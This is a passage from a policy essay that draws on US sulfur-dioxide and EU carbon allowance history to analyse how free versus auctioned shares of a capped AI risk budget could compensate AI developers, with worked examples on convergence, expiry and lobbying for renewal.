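The dirtiest units, which had emitted at least 1.2 pounds, received allowances for about 36% of their past emissions, compared with 41% under the simple rule. The cleanest units received allowances for more than twice what they had emitted. Compared with the average of the three more plausible rules, California gained about 62,000 allowances a year and New York 59,000, while West Virginia lost 94,000 and Pennsylvania 88,000. West Virginia and Pennsylvania had been among the most stubborn opponents of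 acid rain controls.

By 1990 those opponents could no longer block a bill. George Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, had replaced Ronald Reagan, and George Mitchell of Maine, who wanted acid rain controls, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia as Senate majority leader. The sponsors still needed a majority, but they depended less on the coal states. *Acid Deposition Control* (Garrett and Winner 1992) describes one of the resulting compromises. States with clean plants objected to the extra allowances for the Midwest, so Congress gave them a bonus too. It also created a bonus for "high growth states", a category that only Florida fit.

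The members with the most power over the bill did not consistently win the most for their states, contrary to what simple accounts of lobbying predict. Some did well, such as the North Dakota senator who chaired the environment committee and obtained a special rule for his state's lignite plants. But the chairmen of the House committee and subcommittee that handled acid rain came from Michigan and Indiana, and both states did badly in Phase II. Illinois did well in both phases and Georgia did badly in both, for reasons that Joskow and Schmalensee could not identify.

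Politically important states, such as large states with a close race for governor, tended to do better. But one measure of a state's importance and one measure of how dirty its plants were together explained only 18–40% of the variation between states.

The coal states may also have wanted something other than allowances. Congress set aside 3.5 million Phase I allowances mainly for utilities that installed scrubbers, which let them keep burning high-sulfur coal. A proposal for generous aid to miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote.

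Joskow and Schmalensee did not simulate a vote on an auction, so the law might still have failed without any free allowances. But their results count against the stronger claim that a government has to give polluters allowances in proportion to their past pollution.

### How much compensation would have been enough

A cap usually costs a company much less than the value of the allowances it needs, because customers pay part of it through higher prices. Bovenberg and Goulder (2001), in *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, calculated the difference with a model of the whole American economy. They put a charge of $25 a ton on the carbon in fossil fuels, which in the model is equivalent to selling permits at that price.

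If fuel producers received no help, coal companies lost 28% of their value and oil and gas producers lost 5%. To prevent these losses, the government had to give away only 4.3% of the coal industry's permits and 15% of the oil and gas industry's. Giving away all the permits made coal companies worth eleven times as much as before.

Free permits also cost the rest of the economy money, since the government could have sold them and used the revenue to cut income taxes. Each ton of carbon dioxide avoided cost $60 with no free permits, $64 with just enough to protect the fuel producers and $95 with all permits free, before counting any benefit to the climate.

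Other estimates are similar. Burtraw, Palmer and colleagues (2002), in *The Effect on Asset Values*, found that 7.5% of auction revenue would preserve the value of existing power plants. Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, concluded that giving away less than 15% of allowances would generally be enough to prevent profit losses.

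These figures describe whole industries, and some groups would still lose. In Bovenberg and Goulder's model, oil refineries and electric utilities lost about 5% of their value because the free permits went to the companies that extracted the fuel. The model also assumes that workers can change industries at no cost, which leaves out the miners the Senate argued about. The share of allowances that must be free is small only where companies can raise their prices. A steelmaker that passed on 7% of its carbon costs, the rate Neuhoff and Ritz inferred from stock prices, would need about 93% of its allowances free.

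Compensation could be more expensive for AI because there are few sellers. In the earlier example of three identical developers, a limit on output raised each one's profit from $225 million to $300 million, because the price rose to $70 while the cost stayed at $40. If the government sold permits for that output at the full $30 margin, the developers would earn nothing. To preserve their old profits, it would have to give away three quarters of the permits. Coal companies needed a far smaller share because their profits had been small compared with the value of the permits. But giving the AI developers every permit would leave their profits a third higher than before the cap.

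### How American allowances lost their value

Because Congress declared in 1990 that allowances were not property, it could cut their number or abolish them without facing a constitutional claim for compensation. Joskow and Schmalensee still thought changing the allocations would be politically difficult. Companies traded allowances freely, and EPA had assigned them for years beyond 2010 so that owners would rely on them.

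The allowances became almost worthless without Congress changing the allocations. In 2005 EPA issued a stricter rule for eastern states, under which utilities would eventually have had to give up two or more allowances for each ton they emitted. The price of an allowance rose above $1,000. In 2008 a federal court ruled that EPA had no authority to devalue Congress's allowances this way. EPA's replacement rule, issued in 2011, created new allowances and did not accept the old ones. Utilities had meanwhile installed so many scrubbers that their emissions were far below the original national cap, so hardly anyone needed the old allowances. By 2012 they were selling for less than a dollar at EPA's auction.

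Allowances that utilities had saved for later lost nearly all their value. A developer that expected the same treatment would have less reason to save risk units by taking precautions early. But an AI regulator would probably need the power to cut allowances more than EPA did, since assessors might discover that they had been underestimating risk, and the regulator would then have to shrink every share within weeks. If the shares were property, the government might have to buy them back first.

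### Europe's unfinished withdrawal

After the windfall profits, the EU moved most power companies to auctions in 2013, but it kept free allowances for manufacturers because they faced foreign competition.

The EU's carbon border charge was supposed to remove that reason by making importers of steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer and hydrogen pay for carbon too. A 2023 law reduces free allocation in these industries as the charge takes effect. Companies receive 97.5% of their normal free allocation in 2026, 90% in 2028, 51.5% in 2030 and nothing from 2034.

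In July 2026, the European Commission proposed slowing the phase-out of free allowances, which had barely begun. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026), industries covered by the border charge would receive free allowances until 2038, and other companies would also receive them after 2030. The cap would fall more slowly in the 2030s. The headline of CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes the proposal to industry pressure.

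Parliament has gone further. In October it voted 474 to 82 to increase industry's free allowances for 2026–2030, according to Votemap's *Free emission allowances for industry 2026–2030*, an automated record of European votes. CAN Europe's *Reaction* (2026), a statement from a network of climate groups, reports that Parliament's environment committee agreed on December 7 to slightly tougher emission cuts than the Commission wanted but significantly more free allowances. Euronews' *ETS survives key vote but still faces centre-right rebellion* (2026) indicates that the committee's deal is not secure either. The 2034 date remains the law until Parliament and the national governments agree on a final text.

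Peter Liese, who is steering the reform through Parliament, argues that industry needs the money to pay for cleaner production (Neder 2026, *EU ETS amendments*, a critical analysis for Sandbag). The Commission's proposal would attach conditions to the free allowances, making them more like a subsidy for investment than a reward for past activity. CAN Europe thinks the committee's version lacks strong enough conditions.

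### Whose consent an AI risk budget would need

No one has negotiated an AI risk budget, so the emissions cases can only suggest who would have to agree to one. Sulfur allowances could win votes across the country because all but three states had power plants that received them. Risk shares would go to a handful of companies, so most members of Congress would gain nothing for their states by giving the shares away, whereas revenue from selling them could go to any state.

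A government would not legally need developers' consent to impose a cap, but developers could lobby against it, challenge it in court or move work abroad. Some may accept a limit without being paid. Amodei called for coordinated limits on AI progress and did not ask for free shares, although he wanted companies to keep their commercial advantage. But a company can support limits in general and still fight the particular one that binds it.

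Foreign governments are different because nobody can impose a cap on the United States or China. Each would have to prefer the agreement to having none, which probably rules out drastically cutting either side's share on the first day. The practical argument for starting near the existing division is therefore strongest between countries, although the moral argument for it is weaker there.

A regulator does need developers' knowledge of their own models. EPA could rely on smokestack monitors and automatic penalties. As Garrett and Winner explain, a utility that emitted a ton too much owed $2,000 and lost an allowance the following year. A government can require AI developers to give assessors access, but the assessors would also need engineers to explain ambiguous results candidly and report problems that an outsider might never find, which is hard to require.

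Paying for that help may be worthwhile, but shares based on past activity are a poor way to do it, since a company receives them whether it helps or not. A regulator could instead pay companies for each serious safety problem they disclose in their own models, as software companies already pay outsiders who report security flaws. The rewards would have to be low enough that companies could not profit by creating problems to report. The regulator could also suspend a company's share for withholding information, though assessors might hesitate to use such a severe penalty for a minor failure.

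### Money instead of permission

Cash could also replace free shares as compensation for the cap itself. In the four-developer example, the 100 units of risk are worth $11 million each, so an auction would raise $1.1 billion a year. Returning all of it to A, B and C in proportion to their past risk would give them as much as free shares would. Returning 15% would cost $165 million and leave $935 million for other uses, such as safety research or help for customers who lose a service.

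If the government compensated developers with cash instead of free units, developer A couldn't refuse to sell units to D, because it would never have held them for free. The government could also stop the payments without taking away anyone's permission to operate. It would have to fix the payments in advance, because reimbursing whatever developers spent on precautions would give them no reason to look for cheaper ones.

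The disadvantage is political, because voters would see the government paying companies to stop endangering them. Free shares transfer just as much money, but the transfer does not appear in a budget. That might make free shares more attractive to a politician trying to pass a cap and less attractive to a voter.

The government could also compensate companies in ways that cost it little, such as giving clear antitrust guidance to those that cooperate on safety. Protecting companies from lawsuits would be riskier, because it would further weaken their financial reasons to prevent disasters.

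### Expiring shares, auctions and convergence

If a government gave shares away, it could limit how long it did so. The table shows what A would receive under several rules if the price stayed at $11 million a unit. Convergence means moving in equal steps from shares based on past risk to equal shares for all four developers.

| Rule | A's free units in years 1–5 | Value over five years |
|---|---|---|
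| Permanent grandfathering | 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | $4,125 million |
| Convergence to equal shares | 75, 62.5, 50, 37.5, 25 | $2,750 million |
| Expiry over three years, then auctions | 75, 50, 25, 0, 0 | $1,650 million |
| 15% free, the rest auctioned | 11.25 every year | $619 million |
| Full auction | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $0 |

Convergence gives A time to adjust and gives D a growing share, from nothing in the first year to 25 units in the fifth. It suits countries better than companies, because countries can converge on equal shares per person, while equal shares per company would reward A for splitting itself in two. Every new developer would also reduce the others' shares, giving them another reason to keep newcomers out.

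Under expiry, the government never has to decide what a fair permanent division would be. If the units cannot be sold, however, a developer may hurry to do its riskiest work before the free ones run out. (With trading, this matters less, because using a free unit always means giving up its price.)

An auction from the start treats D like everyone else, provided that D can raise the money and A can't buy up the whole budget. But it also gives the incumbents the most reason to oppose the law. Giving away 15% of the allowances would soften that opposition at a cost of $825 million over five years, of which A would receive $619 million. The example of the three developers showed that the right fraction for AI could be much higher.

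The length of the transition matters more for AI than the choice between these rules. If the most dangerous period lasted 30 months, A would still hold half of the risk budget when it ended under the five-year convergence, and a phase-out as slow as the EU's would hardly have started. Free shares would have to shrink every few months for the phase-out to have any effect in time.

### A lobby for renewal

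The most serious objection to temporary free shares is that they may not stay temporary. Renewing A's 75 units for one more year would be worth $825 million. If A could raise the chance of renewal by ten percentage points by spending $50 million on lobbying, it would gain $82.5 million on average. Each member of the public would lose too little from renewal to spend money opposing it. Bovenberg and Goulder mention this imbalance, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965, as a reason industries can have more influence than households in climate politics.

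Europe's manufacturers fit the pattern. CAN Europe values the nearly 500 million allowances that the EU gave away in 2024 at more than €32 billion, and the date for ending free allocation is already in doubt, eight years ahead. The 2023 schedule made that date easier to challenge because it withdraws only a tenth of the free allowances by 2028, so companies still have most of them to defend.

But companies cannot always protect their free allowances. European power companies lost most of theirs, despite having made billions from them, and American utilities could not stop sulfur allowances from becoming worthless. The coal states lost the fight over Phase II in 1990, even though they had far more at stake per person than the clean states. European industry is also divided. According to CAN Europe, six steelmakers that are together investing more than €10 billion in low-emission steel have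 asked the EU not to hold down the carbon price artificially, because their investments depend on it.

It is also unclear how much of the lobbying results from free allowances. Manufacturers facing high energy prices and cheap imports would have asked for relief even if they had always paid for their allowances. In that case they might have demanded a looser cap, which would be worse for the climate than giving away more of the allowances under the same cap.

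Free shares can give a company a reason to defend the cap. With 75 free units, A spends $605 million a year on precautions and earns $385 million from selling 35 units, for a net cost of $220 million. If the government raised the budget from 100 to 110 units and auctioned the extra ten, the price would fall to about $10.2 million per unit and A's net cost would rise to $246 million, so A would oppose the change. If the government instead gave the extra units to the incumbents in the old proportions, A's net cost would fall to $170 million, and A would lobby for as many of them as it could get.

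Foreign competition may better explain which industries kept their free allowances than the amount of money at stake does. Power companies had few foreign rivals, while steelmakers had many. AI developers would resemble steelmakers, because they could argue every year that ending their free shares would help China. A border charge might counter that argument for steel, but a government could not easily tax the advantage a foreign developer gained by taking more risk. The government would have a better chance of ending free shares if it made the largest cut in the first year, before companies had planned around having the shares, and required a new vote to restore any that had expired.
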